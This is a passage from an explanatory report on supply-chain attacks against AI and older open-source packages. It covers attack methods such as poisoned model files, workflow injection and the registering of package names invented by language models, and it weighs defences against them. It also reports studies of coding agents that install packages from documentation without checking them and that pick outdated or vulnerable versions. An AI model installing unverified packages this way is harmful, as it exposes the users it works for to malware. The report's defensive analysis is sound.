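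The framework's release speed was similar to LiteLLM's. Version 1.0.1 came out on 10 April and version 1.26.0 on 12 November (PyPI, 2026), which works out to a new minor version about every eight days. At that pace, another release five days later would not have seemed unusual. However, the cause of the break-in is unknown, so it can't be attributed to the release speed.

### One name in two places

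In December 2022, an attacker used a method called dependency confusion to reach PyTorch's users without stealing any access. PyTorch's nightly builds needed a package called torchtriton, which the developers kept on their own download site. Nobody had registered that name on PyPI, so the attacker did. When users installed a nightly build, pip checked both sites and downloaded the attacker's package instead of the developers' package.

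The false package affected people who installed a nightly build on Linux with pip between 25 and 30 December. Users of PyTorch's stable versions were not affected. The package was downloaded more than 2,300 times, but the malicious code ran only if a program imported it. The code then collected login keys and up to 1,000 files from the user's home folder. The person who received the data claimed to be a security researcher and to have deleted it, but victims had no way to check.

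Code review could have prevented this if the reviewer had asked where the installer would look for the dependency's name. The danger was already public, because in February 2021 the researcher Alex Birsan had described using the same trick to run code inside Apple, Microsoft and dozens of other companies. PyTorch made the mistake even though it already belonged to a foundation and had a very large number of contributors. After the attack, the developers renamed the dependency and reserved its new name on PyPI.

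### Counterfeits and the advantage of a new name

On 19 May 2025, someone published three packages on PyPI that falsely claimed to be software kits for Alibaba's AI Labs. They were available for less than 24 hours, and ReversingLabs, a security company, estimates that people or automated systems downloaded them about 1,600 times. The packages collected the user's login name, network address and Git settings, and looked for the employer's name in the files of a Chinese video-meeting program. The attacker was therefore probably targeting developers in China, though it is unclear how those developers would have found the packages.

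In two of the three, the attacker hid the malicious code inside a PyTorch model file, which is essentially a zipped pickle, so loading it can run code. ReversingLabs, which sells a tool that checks model files, argues that this was a good hiding place because most security tools had only begun to check them. The argument is sound, because a scanner that reads only Python source would have found a package loading a model, which is what an AI package normally does.

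DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, became world-famous in January 2025 when it released its R1 model. On 29 January, nine days after the release, an attacker uploaded packages called `deepseeek` and `deepseekai` to PyPI. Both stole environment variables, including any API keys. Researchers at the security company Positive Technologies reported the packages and PyPI soon removed them, but by then they had been downloaded 222 times.

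When a product suddenly becomes famous, many people start looking for its package at once, before they know the proper name, which helps imitators. A web developer who has typed `django` for ten years will notice an extra letter, but someone trying DeepSeek for the first time had no familiar name to compare with `deepseekai`. There was also no official DeepSeek package to find, as the company told Python users to install OpenAI's library.

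The usual warning signs also don't distinguish fake packages from real ones when a product is new. A two-day-old package with one version and no reputation looks suspicious if it claims to be a database library from 2009, but the official package for a product launched two days ago looks the same.

AI developers also make names hard to learn. MemTensor's product is MemOS, but its PyPI package is `MemoryOS`, and programmers import it as `memos`. OpenClaw was previously called Clawdbot and then Moltbot. Language models also recommend packages that nobody has published, and attackers can register the invented names.

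Imitation can be hard to prove. On 16 April 2026, six days after version 1.0.1 of Microsoft's agent-framework came out on PyPI, OSV's *MAL-2026-2725* (2026) listed a malicious npm package called `agent-framework-web`. The package looks like an attempt to profit from Microsoft's launch, but "agent framework" is also a general term, and the record contains only a finding of malicious code, without details of what the package did or whom it imitated.

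### The same methods outside AI

On 27 March 2026, three days after the first LiteLLM hijacking, the same group published two malicious versions of telnyx, a telephone and messaging package. Akamai's *The Telnyx SDK on PyPI Compromise* attributes this to credentials stolen earlier in the campaign. Telnyx removed the versions within a few hours and then adopted Trusted Publishing, as LiteLLM did. Nobody has published a count of victims.

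The malicious code in the Telnyx package downloaded a sound file with a program hidden inside it. The file was called `ringtone.wav` on Linux and `hangup.wav` on Windows, names that suit a telephone company. Like the attack on the AI kit, which used a model file, this one used a type of file that people think of as data and that fit the product.

The backdoor in XZ Utils also used this idea, hiding its code in the compression tool's compressed test files. XZ Utils is a set of programs and a library that nearly every Linux system includes, and it has been developed since the 2000s. For most of that time it depended on one unpaid maintainer, Lasse Collin. In June 2022, Collin wrote publicly that long-term mental health problems had limited the time available for the project. Several accounts, probably fake, complained about the slow progress and urged Collin to share control. A contributor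 using the name Jia Tan, who had been sending useful changes since 2021, gradually became a second maintainer.

Jia Tan published version 5.6.0 on 24 February 2024 and 5.6.1 on 9 March. Both contained a hidden program that let the attacker run commands through the remote login service on some Linux systems. Part of the program was visible in the repository as test files, but the instructions that activated it were only in the release archives. Andres Freund, a software engineer at Microsoft, discovered the program on 28 March after noticing that logins took about half a second too long, and he made it public the next day.

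The XZ attacker was one of the two people who could approve changes, so approval was little assurance that a change was safe. Nobody stole the publishing rights, so this wasn't strictly a hijacked release. The backdoored versions were public for 34 days, far longer than in any AI hijacking described here, but there are no known victims. Most people get XZ from a Linux distribution, and those versions had only reached test and fast-moving editions, whereas a malicious PyPI release can reach users within minutes.

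Chalk, which colours text in a terminal, and debug, which prints messages for programmers, are small npm packages from the early 2010s. On 8 September 2025, their maintainer Josh Junon received an email that appeared to come from npm and asked him to update his account's two-factor authentication. Junon followed the link, and the attacker took over the account and published malicious versions of 18 packages that together had more than two billion downloads a week. The malicious versions were up for about two hours and tried to redirect cryptocurrency payments made in a web browser. Researchers could trace only trivial thefts.

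On 31 March 2026, attackers who had taken over a maintainer's account published malicious versions of Axios, a JavaScript library for sending web requests that has existed since 2014. Those versions were available for about three hours.

Attackers have also exploited the kind of weakness found in Ultralytics in other types of software. In April 2026, attackers injected commands into the GitHub workflow of Elementary, a tool for monitoring data, and used its real pipeline to publish a malicious version. The developers removed it about 12 hours later, according to ITPro's *Compromised open source package pushed malicious Elementary CLI release to developers*. On 11 May, an attacker combined a workflow that ran on strangers' pull requests with a poisoned build cache to publish 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a popular collection of tools for building websites. StepSecurity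 explains that Trusted Publishing didn't prevent the attack because the attacker took the short-lived publishing token from the pipeline's memory.

| Software | Date | How the attacker got in | Time available | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AI** | | | | |
| torchtriton | December 2022 | Registered an unclaimed name on PyPI | About 5 days | Over 2,300 downloads |
| Ultralytics | December 2024 | Command in a branch name, then an old token | Up to 12 hours per version in the first wave | Miners on users' machines |
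| DeepSeek imitations | January 2025 | Published new packages | Removed the same day | 222 downloads |
| Alibaba imitations | May 2025 | Published new packages | Under 24 hours | About 1,600 downloads |
| MemOS | September 2026 | Made release workflows reveal their tokens | Over 3 hours on npm | No reliable count |
| agent-framework | November 2026 | Unknown, probably a direct upload | About 45 minutes | At most 50 batches of stolen data |
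| **Other software** | | | | |
| XZ Utils | February–March 2024 | Became a maintainer | 34 days | No known victims |
| chalk, debug and 16 others | September 2025 | False email to the maintainer | About 2 hours | Trivial thefts |
| Telnyx | March 2026 | Credentials stolen in earlier attacks | A few hours | No reliable count |
| axios | March 2026 | Took over a maintainer's account | About 3 hours | No reliable count |
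| Elementary | April 2026 | Command injection in a workflow | About 12 hours | No reliable count |

### Why attackers might prefer either

The critics can point out that an AI agent often runs with keys to several paid services and also handles private conversations, so the MemOS attacker could collect both from the same process. The experts 林 cites make the same argument, and add that few AI projects have thought through the dangers of their dependencies. Users of AI packages also have good reason to want the newest version, which may be the only one that supports a new model, so they may install a malicious release before somebody removes it.

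Attackers can reach far more victims through mature packages. Chalk, debug and the other 16 packages had nearly 50,000 times as many weekly downloads as agent-framework. Many of those downloads went to build machines and programmers' laptops, which hold cloud passwords and AI keys, so an attacker can steal OpenAI keys without going through an AI package.

Some attackers don't seem to choose between AI packages and mature software, since a stolen token gives them access to whichever packages it covers. The TanStack attack was part of a wave that hit 170 packages in one night, according to SafeDep's *Mass Supply Chain Attack Hits TanStack, Mistral AI npm and PyPI Packages*. The victims included the French AI company Mistral and makers of business software and web tools. Microsoft reported that in July, attackers published five malicious versions of AsyncAPI packages within about ninety minutes.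 Programmers use AsyncAPI to describe how systems exchange messages.

The critics could fairly object that XZ and chalk were old and popular but not fully mature, because they had no organisation behind them. Maturity here includes a dependable way to replace a tired maintainer, which XZ lacked. PHP, a programming language with many experienced developers, handled an attack much better in March 2021. Attackers added a backdoor to its source code under the names of two well-known developers, and others noticed it within hours during routine review, before it reached any release.

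NumPy and Django have no well-known hijacked release either, but that proves very little, because most packages of any kind have never had one.

### Counting the packages that nobody hijacked

The table can't show whether attackers hijack AI packages more often, because it leaves out the packages they didn't hijack. It also depends on which attacks people chose to write about. Security companies publish most of the reports, and an attack on a famous AI product is more newsworthy than one on a date formatter.

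A rate needs a denominator, the number of packages that an attacker could have hijacked and the time for which researchers watched them:

$$\text{hijackings per thousand packages per year} = 1000 \times \frac{\text{packages hijacked}}{\text{packages watched} \times \text{years}}$$

Comparing hijacking rates requires a count of AI packages, which depends heavily on the definition, for example on whether a general data tool counts once its developers add a chatbot. Suppose researchers watched 15,000 popular packages for a year and found six hijacked AI packages and twelve others. If 1,000 of the 15,000 were AI packages, the rates would be 6 per thousand for AI and about 0.9 for the rest, and the critics would have a strong case. If 5,000 were AI packages, the same incidents would give both groups a rate of 1.2 per thousand.

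A study could start with the 15,000 PyPI packages that Gallagher and Dimmendaal sorted. For each AI package, researchers would pick several non-AI packages first released in the same year, with about as many downloads. They should use download figures from before the study period, since a hijacking can change a package's popularity. They would then search the advisories for hijacked releases of every package in both groups. They would have to read each record, because databases of malicious packages mix hijackings with counterfeits, and some records have as little detail as the one for `agent-framework-web`.

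Even this study would be difficult because hijackings are rare. If two in every thousand ordinary packages were hijacked each year, 1,000 of them would have about six hijackings in three years, and 1,000 AI packages with twice the risk would have about twelve. Even if both groups had the same risk, chance would split 18 hijackings at least that unevenly about one time in four. Choosing five comparison packages for each AI package would help, but the study would still need several years of data unless the difference in risk was large.

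One campaign can also distort the count. The May wave would add as many as 170 packages to that year's total, although they were all hijacked in the same night. Udinmwen (2026), in *Amazon warns AI is giving North Korean hackers a dangerous advantage*, reports that Amazon attributes the 2026 surge in attacks on trusted packages to a single North Korean group. TeamPCP hijacked both LiteLLM, in March, and Telnyx. If a handful of groups carry out most hijackings, the rates partly measure where those groups happened to find a working token. Researchers should therefore count each organisation once per campaign, however many of its packages were hijacked.

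To find out whether review makes a difference, researchers would also need to record how each project handled releases before the attack, including whether it still had long-lived tokens and whether a stranger's pull request could start a privileged workflow. Ultralytics had both weaknesses in December 2024. Nobody knows how many packages in either group have them now.

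## How people install AI packages, and which safeguards work

A hijacked release harms only the people who install it before somebody removes it, so the damage depends on users' habits as well as the project's. In the March attack on LiteLLM, PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of the two malicious versions in the 2 hours and 32 minutes before it quarantined the package.

### How many people took the newest version

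PyPI compared this count with LiteLLM's normal traffic of about 15 to 20 million installs a week. A week has 10,080 minutes and the attack lasted 152, so:

$$\text{expected installs} = \frac{\text{installs per week}}{10{,}080} \times 152$$

| | Lower traffic | Higher traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Installs per week | 15 million | 20 million |
| Installs per minute | 1,488 | 1,984 |
| Expected installs in 152 minutes | 226,000 | 302,000 |
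| Malicious downloads as a share of these | 53% | 39% |

PyPI rounded the result to 40–50% and concluded that these installs were unpinned, meaning they fetched whatever version was newest. The inference is reasonable because hardly anyone would have pinned a version released an hour earlier.

The percentage itself is less certain. The calculation assumes that people install LiteLLM at a steady rate all week, but the attack fell in the middle of a Tuesday in Europe, when traffic was probably above average. Security companies also download new releases to examine them. And pip keeps copies of downloaded files, so a new release causes a burst of downloads from unpinned machines that would otherwise have reused their copy. All three effects make the unpinned share look too high. Underestimating normal traffic would do the same. If normal traffic is the 95 million downloads a month that *Hardening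 Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* gives, the share falls to about 36%.

There is also an error in the other direction, because a requirement such as `litellm<1.82` isn't pinned but would have kept the malicious versions out. A cautious estimate is that between a third and a half of LiteLLM downloads took the newest version without anyone choosing it.

The LiteLLM figure alone can't show that users of AI packages pin versions less often, because nobody has published the same figure for a mature package, and PyPI did not work one out for telnyx. They may well pin less, since they often want support for the latest model. The comparison would be easy to make because PyPI's download records are public and show the version and time of each download. A researcher could take an ordinary release of NumPy or Django and count how many downloads in the next 152 minutes were of the new version.

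Some AI coding agents, programs in which a language model writes code and runs commands, are also configured to use packages without a fixed version. In *Scanning the Harness*, Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues (2026) examined the configuration files of 2,660 agent setups in public repositories. Of the setups that configured MCP servers, 24.5% named at least one package without fixing its version. The researchers did not measure what the agents installed.

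### Package names that models invent

People also install packages that language models recommend, but models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. In *We Have a Package for You!* (2024), Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues asked 16 models for Python and JavaScript code. Some prompts were questions from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers help each other, and a language model wrote the rest. In 576,000 code samples, commercial models invented an average of at least 5.2% of the packages they mentioned, and open models invented 21.7%. The samples contained 205,474 different invented names.

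An attacker can ask the same models similar questions, note which invented package names recur, and publish malware under one of them. PyPI's Seth Larson suggested the name "slopsquatting" for this practice in April 2025, according to Nesbitt's *slopsquatting meets dependency confusion* (2025). Checking that a package exists does not protect users once the attacker has registered the name.

Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, ran the same prompts on five newer models in April 2026. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they mentioned did not exist, about the same rate as for the best commercial models of 2024. The open model, DeepSeek V3.2, did no worse than the others. These figures replace higher ones from earlier versions of the study, which counted some correct code as wrong. A Python package can have one name for installation and another for import, as MemOS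 does, and the earlier check treated such import names as invented.

The five models Churilov tested had 104 invented package names in common. *WildCode Revisited* (2025) found that newer models mostly make one-off mistakes, but the two findings can both be true. The shared names are less than 5% of the 2,282 that Churilov's models invented, yet by Churilov's counts they account for 42% of the times a model mentioned a nonexistent package. An attacker can ignore the one-off names and register a few of the shared ones, though the registries block some of them.

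Small models that people run on their own computers invent package names much more often. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested eight models, some of them very small, and about 25% of the Python packages they named did not exist. Letting the models look up real packages first cut this to about 12%.

Attackers have made little use of invented names so far. Churilov accidentally left the list of shared names on the public internet for six months. During that period, people registered 25 of the 2,282 invented names, about 1%, and published names were registered no more often than unpublished ones. The groups were small, so this comparison could have missed anything short of a large effect. At least one of the 25 packages contained malware, and some of the others may belong to researchers who wanted to keep attackers from using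 the names. Models also suggested at least 23 names that had once belonged to malicious packages, which the registries had already removed.

In the best-known test of the danger, the security researcher Bar Lanyado published a harmless package called `huggingface-cli` because AI models kept generating the command `pip install huggingface-cli`. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, offers a command called `huggingface-cli`, but the package that contains it is `huggingface_hub`. Lanyado's package had 30,000 downloads in three months, according to Willison's *1st April 2024* (2024). ITPro's *Hackers take advantage of AI hallucinations to sneak malicious software packages* adds that he also uploaded a dummy package to distinguish people's downloads from those of automated scanners.

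*Hallucination Creates Security Holes* puts the total at more than 15,000 downloads and notes that the cause is unknown, so it is unclear how many came from a model's advice. A news report in the AI Incident Database found that Alibaba's instructions for one of its research projects included the command to install the package, so some people may have copied it from there. Many others would have guessed the wrong package name on their own, because the real command is called `huggingface-cli`.

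Package names invented by language models are a danger to everyone who programs with these models, whatever they are building. These names aren't evidence that AI packages get too little review, because a project's own review can't stop a stranger from registering a name the project never used.

### When an agent does the installing

A person who copies an install command could notice a strange package name, but a coding agent can choose and install a package without showing anyone. Adebayo (2026), in *How AI coding tools could amplify software supply-chain attacks*, reports that agents install about 70 packages a month on a typical company computer, not counting their dependencies. The figure comes from Bloom Security, which sells protection against this risk and whose customers may use agents more than other companies do.

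Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus (2026), in *YUL*, tested which package versions agents choose by giving two agents 60 programming tasks, three times each, without mentioning any package. In the runs that used the expected package, Claude Opus 5.5 asked for an outdated version 29% of the time and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did so 39% of the time. Most of these cases involved GitHub Actions, reusable steps that developers use to build release pipelines. The agents wrote the version numbers for these steps from memory, and every one was out of date.

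On PyPI and npm, neither agent ever chose an outdated version, mainly because the install commands they used fetch the newest one. Installing the newest version protects users against known flaws but exposes them to hijacked releases. An agent that added LiteLLM to a project this way at noon UTC on 24 March would have installed the malware.

YUL, the researchers' tool, would make this problem worse. It looks up each package an agent requests and rejects any requirement that excludes the latest release. In their test, 93% of Claude's outdated choices and 96% of DeepSeek's ended up on the newest version. But during the March attack, YUL would have rejected a pin on the clean version 1.82.6 and directed the agent to the compromised 1.82.8. A safer tool would require the newest version that is at least a few days old, with an exception for newer releases that fix a known flaw.

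*Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (Singla, Çakar and colleagues, 2026) compared the choices of AI agents and people in 117,062 changes to projects' dependencies. When agents added or updated a package, they picked a version with a publicly known vulnerability 2.46% of the time, compared with 1.64% for people. Overall, the agents introduced 98 more vulnerable dependencies than they fixed, while people fixed 1,316 more than they introduced.

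The second comparison is weaker than it looks. The human pull requests in the study changed an average of nearly ten dependencies each, while the agents' changed fewer than two. Many of the human ones may have been routine updates, which are meant to replace old versions, whereas an agent adding a feature has few old flaws to fix. Singla and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't match the tasks. The difference between 2.46% and 1.64% is more informative, though it has the same problem.

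According to *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (2026), agents also follow the installation instructions in a project's documentation without checking the package's name, source or version, but the same models detect an attack in those instructions when asked to look for one. A short security instruction, combined with an automatic check before installation, closed most of that gap.

### Lock files

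Anyone who had locked LiteLLM to an older version before 24 March kept getting that version throughout the attack. Of these safeguards, only a lock file works even if nobody detects the malware, because the installer rejects any file whose checksum isn't listed there. Common Python tools such as uv can create a lock file with a single command.

Someone has to keep the list of locked versions up to date, because a locked version keeps its flaws until a person or a bot replaces it. About a fifth of the pinned versions in Liu and colleagues' study of language-model repositories had known vulnerabilities. A lock file also gives no protection during an update. If a developer had updated the list during the attack, it would have recorded the malware's checksum, and the installer would then have accepted only the malicious version.

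Lock files suit finished applications better than libraries. If two libraries required different exact versions of the same dependency, nobody could install them together, so libraries normally allow a range of versions. The developer of the final application therefore has to lock every package, including the dependencies of any agent framework it uses. Someone who types `pip install` while following a tutorial usually has no lock file.

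Companies can go further and install only from a private copy of the registry that contains approved versions, as *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* recommends. Its publisher, Mozilla.ai, makes a rival to LiteLLM, but the advice is sound. However, few small teams have time to approve hundreds of dependencies.

### Cooldowns

Of the 2026 hijackings with a known end, the longest exposed users for about 12 hours, so a three-day cooldown would have blocked all of those releases.

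Older attacks lasted longer. The false torchtriton package stayed on PyPI for about five days, and the XZ backdoor was public for 34. The software engineer William Woodruff examined ten well-known attacks from 2024 and 2025, and *package managers need to cool down* (Nesbitt, 2026) reports that eight of them lasted less than a week. Woodruff estimated that a cooldown would reduce people's exposure by 80–90%. That is probably a little optimistic, because his list leaves out undiscovered attacks, which last the longest.

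Delaying ordinary updates does little harm. LiteLLM published a final version about every 16 hours in November, so a user with a three-day cooldown would have been four or five releases behind, usually without noticing.

Cooldowns can delay urgent security fixes. Attackers were exploiting LiteLLM's database flaw within 36 hours of its disclosure, half the length of a three-day cooldown. Dependabot lets security updates through immediately, according to GitHub's *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown* (2026), but only if the project has published an advisory. Langflow's developers at first closed theirs without publishing it. Pip users have to turn off the cooldown themselves to get an urgent fix, so they need to know the fix exists. Hex, the package manager for Elixir, has a better design because it lifts the cooldown automatically when the version in use has a known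 flaw.

Paterson (2026), in *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider*, objects that people who wait for others to find malware are using them as unpaid testers. According to Brockmeier (2026), in *Dependency-cooldown discussions warm up*, Woodruff replied that the testers are really security companies, which have a financial reason to find malware quickly. In the March attack on LiteLLM, users raised the alarm after the malware crashed a machine, which supports Paterson's objection. However, the reports that triggered the quarantine of telnyx came from PyPI's trusted researchers, which supports Woodruff's reply.

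Paterson would prefer an upload queue, in which the registry itself holds each new release for a while before distributing it. Meanwhile, scanners and volunteers could examine the release, and the registry could notify the project's maintainers. Such a notice would have alerted LiteLLM's developers to a release they had not made. Debian, a Linux distribution, already has a similar delay, with new versions normally spending two to ten days in an experimental edition before moving to the next one. A queue would also delay urgent fixes, and any faster route for those would tempt attackers to use it. Woodruff agreed that queues would be better but doubted that programmers would give up instant publication.

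Few projects adopted a cooldown when they had to turn it on themselves. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) covers 1,462 popular repositories that used Dependabot. Only 135 (9%) had adopted a cooldown by 30 April 2026, ten months after it became available. Most set it to seven days. Of the 75 projects that adopted it purely for security, 43 did so after an automated checking tool warned them.

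In July, GitHub made a three-day wait the default for updates that Dependabot proposes, which probably achieved more than advice would have. But many projects don't use Dependabot, and only 17% of the active, popular repositories that Tanaka and colleagues checked had a configuration file for it. A person or an agent who runs `pip install` still gets the newest version unless someone has set a cooldown in pip. PyPI recommends setting it once for the whole computer, which also covers most agents that run there. Nothing in pip helps people who download a ready-made Docker image, as many of LiteLLM's users did in October.

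### Trusted Publishing and attestations

Trusted Publishing deals with an earlier step, the upload. It leaves no long-lived token to steal, and it produces attestations, signed statements identifying the pipeline that published a file. If a project's releases normally have attestations, a release without one should make people suspicious.

Trusted Publishing nearly eliminates attacks that use stolen PyPI tokens, provided the project also revokes its old tokens, which Ultralytics had failed to do. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* recommends it because it "eliminates the attack vector entirely", but that is wrong for hijacked releases in general, since LiteLLM's official pipeline signed the malware in October. The attestation would have falsely reassured users who checked it.

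npm's version also had a flaw of its own. It identified a trusted repository by its name and not by its permanent number, so someone who obtained an abandoned name could potentially publish the package. According to Adebayo, Bloom Security found more than 1,500 packages open to this kind of attack, with over 10 million downloads between them. GitHub fixed the flaw on 2 October 2026, almost four months after Bloom reported it.

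The method takes maintainers little work after the initial setup, but most haven't adopted it. More than 50,000 PyPI projects use it, according to the Python Developer Tooling Handbook. That is roughly 6% of the 857,000 or so registered names Churilov counted on PyPI, although many of the rest will never publish again.

### Quarantine and automatic detection

A registry can limit the damage from a malicious release by removing it quickly. In March, users were downloading the LiteLLM malware about 780 times a minute, so removing it ten minutes sooner would have prevented about 7,800 downloads.

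Automation hasn't clearly made this faster. In 2024, PyPI (2024) planned to quarantine projects automatically after "enough credible reports" but had not yet decided what "enough" and "credible" meant. The system was working by March 2026, when it quarantined telnyx without waiting for an administrator:

| | LiteLLM | telnyx |
|---|---|---|
| Who decided on the quarantine | PyPI's staff | The automatic system |
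| Upload to first report | 1 hour 19 minutes | 1 hour 45 minutes |
| First report to quarantine | 1 hour 12 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes |

The automatic quarantine took 45 minutes longer than the manual one. Two cases are weak evidence, and LiteLLM had far more users who could send reports. But the automatic system has to wait for several trusted people to agree, so it can't act faster than they do. Its main advantage may be that it works while PyPI's staff are asleep.

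A program that scans every upload could shorten the wait before the first report. PyPI tried this in 2020 and gave up two years later because of false alarms. Montaruli, Compagna and colleagues, in *One Detector Fits All*, built a detector with this problem in mind and tested it on 91,949 packages collected from PyPI over 37 days. On an average day it found 2.48 malicious packages and raised 2.18 false alarms, so the share of alarms that were right was:

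$$\frac{2.48}{2.48 + 2.18} \approx 53\%$$

The researchers had tuned the detector to flag only one harmless package in a thousand. About 2,500 packages arrived each day, so it still produced two or three false alarms daily. Malware is so rare that there were about as many false alarms as real finds. A person can easily check five packages a day, so the result is good for PyPI.

The trial did not measure how much malware the detector missed, because nobody examined all 91,949 packages by hand. Attackers can also adapt. Montaruli and colleagues rewrote known malware to look different but behave the same, and 87% of their attempts got past existing detectors. Training their own detector on such disguised malware made it 2.5 times as robust, but also made it miss a couple of undisguised malicious packages.

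Most malware on PyPI arrives in new packages, so catching it is little evidence that a scanner would detect a few malicious lines in a large, genuine AI package like LiteLLM. AI tools also often run text as code, a practice that triggered false alarms in hexora.

### Can AI do the reviewing?

Much of the critics' complaint is that nobody has time to read thousands of small packages. Language models can read them cheaply. This ought to help obscure AI packages more than well-known older ones, which people already read.

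Helsing's *AI-assisted vetting of software packages* describes how the defence company checks software packages. Companies often judge a package by its popularity and number of maintainers, but Helsing found these measures useless for AI research code, where a good package may have few users and one busy academic maintaining it. Helsing instead uses a small, fast model to scan each package's code for suspicious patterns and pass anything it finds to a large language model. If the larger model also flags the code, a security engineer investigates and decides.

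Helsing reports much shorter review times and says it has caught problems such as packages that quietly sent data about their users to outside servers. But it gives no accuracy figures, and the better model never checks packages that the small model fails to flag. Other users of the same package benefit only if the company reports what it finds.

Searches for accidental flaws have produced stronger evidence. Dong and colleagues' agents found previously unreported flaws, and Zha and colleagues' model-based scanner was far more accurate than an ordinary one. But the results depend heavily on how people use the model. At Trend Micro, a second model rejected most of the agent's reports.

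AI has clearly made it easier to find flaws in AI packages. It is less clear whether it has narrowed the gap in scrutiny between them and mature projects, which can use the same tools and have more people to act on the results. Trail of Bits reviewed LiteLLM after two hijackings had made it notorious. The maintainer of a small wrapper is unlikely to get that kind of attention, and may not have time to fix the flaws a model finds. Agents are also producing more code that needs review, and attackers can use models to study each published fix. Some AI packages now get far better scrutiny than they did in 2024, but there is no sign yet that the typical one does.

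### Who pays

Most of these safeguards depend on people whom users don't pay. PyPI answered 2.56 trillion requests in 2025, according to the Python Developer Tooling Handbook. Alpha-Omega, a Linux Foundation project funded by large technology companies, pays for two of PyPI's security specialists, Mike Fiedler and Seth Larson. If its sponsors stopped funding it, everyone who installs from PyPI would be less safe, including companies that have never contributed.

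The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, puts legal duties on companies that profit from software and connected devices sold in the EU. Manufacturers must check the components they build in, including open-source ones, and fix vulnerabilities throughout a support period that normally lasts at least five years. The act requires them, from 11 September 2026, to report flaws that attackers are exploiting, with a first warning due within 24 hours. Most of the other duties begin on 11 December 2027.

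People who publish free software without any commercial purpose, such as hobbyists who release a wrapper like `shortform`, are exempt. Foundations that support open-source projects for commercial use have lighter duties and face no fines. A company that sells a paid edition of its open-source gateway would probably count as a manufacturer for that edition.

The duty to check `shortform` would instead fall on any company that builds it into a product. If the company finds a vulnerability, it must tell the maintainer and share the code for any fix it has written. This could bring paid reviewers to small AI packages that have never had them. It could equally lead companies to drop a dependency that saves them twenty lines of code and write those lines themselves.
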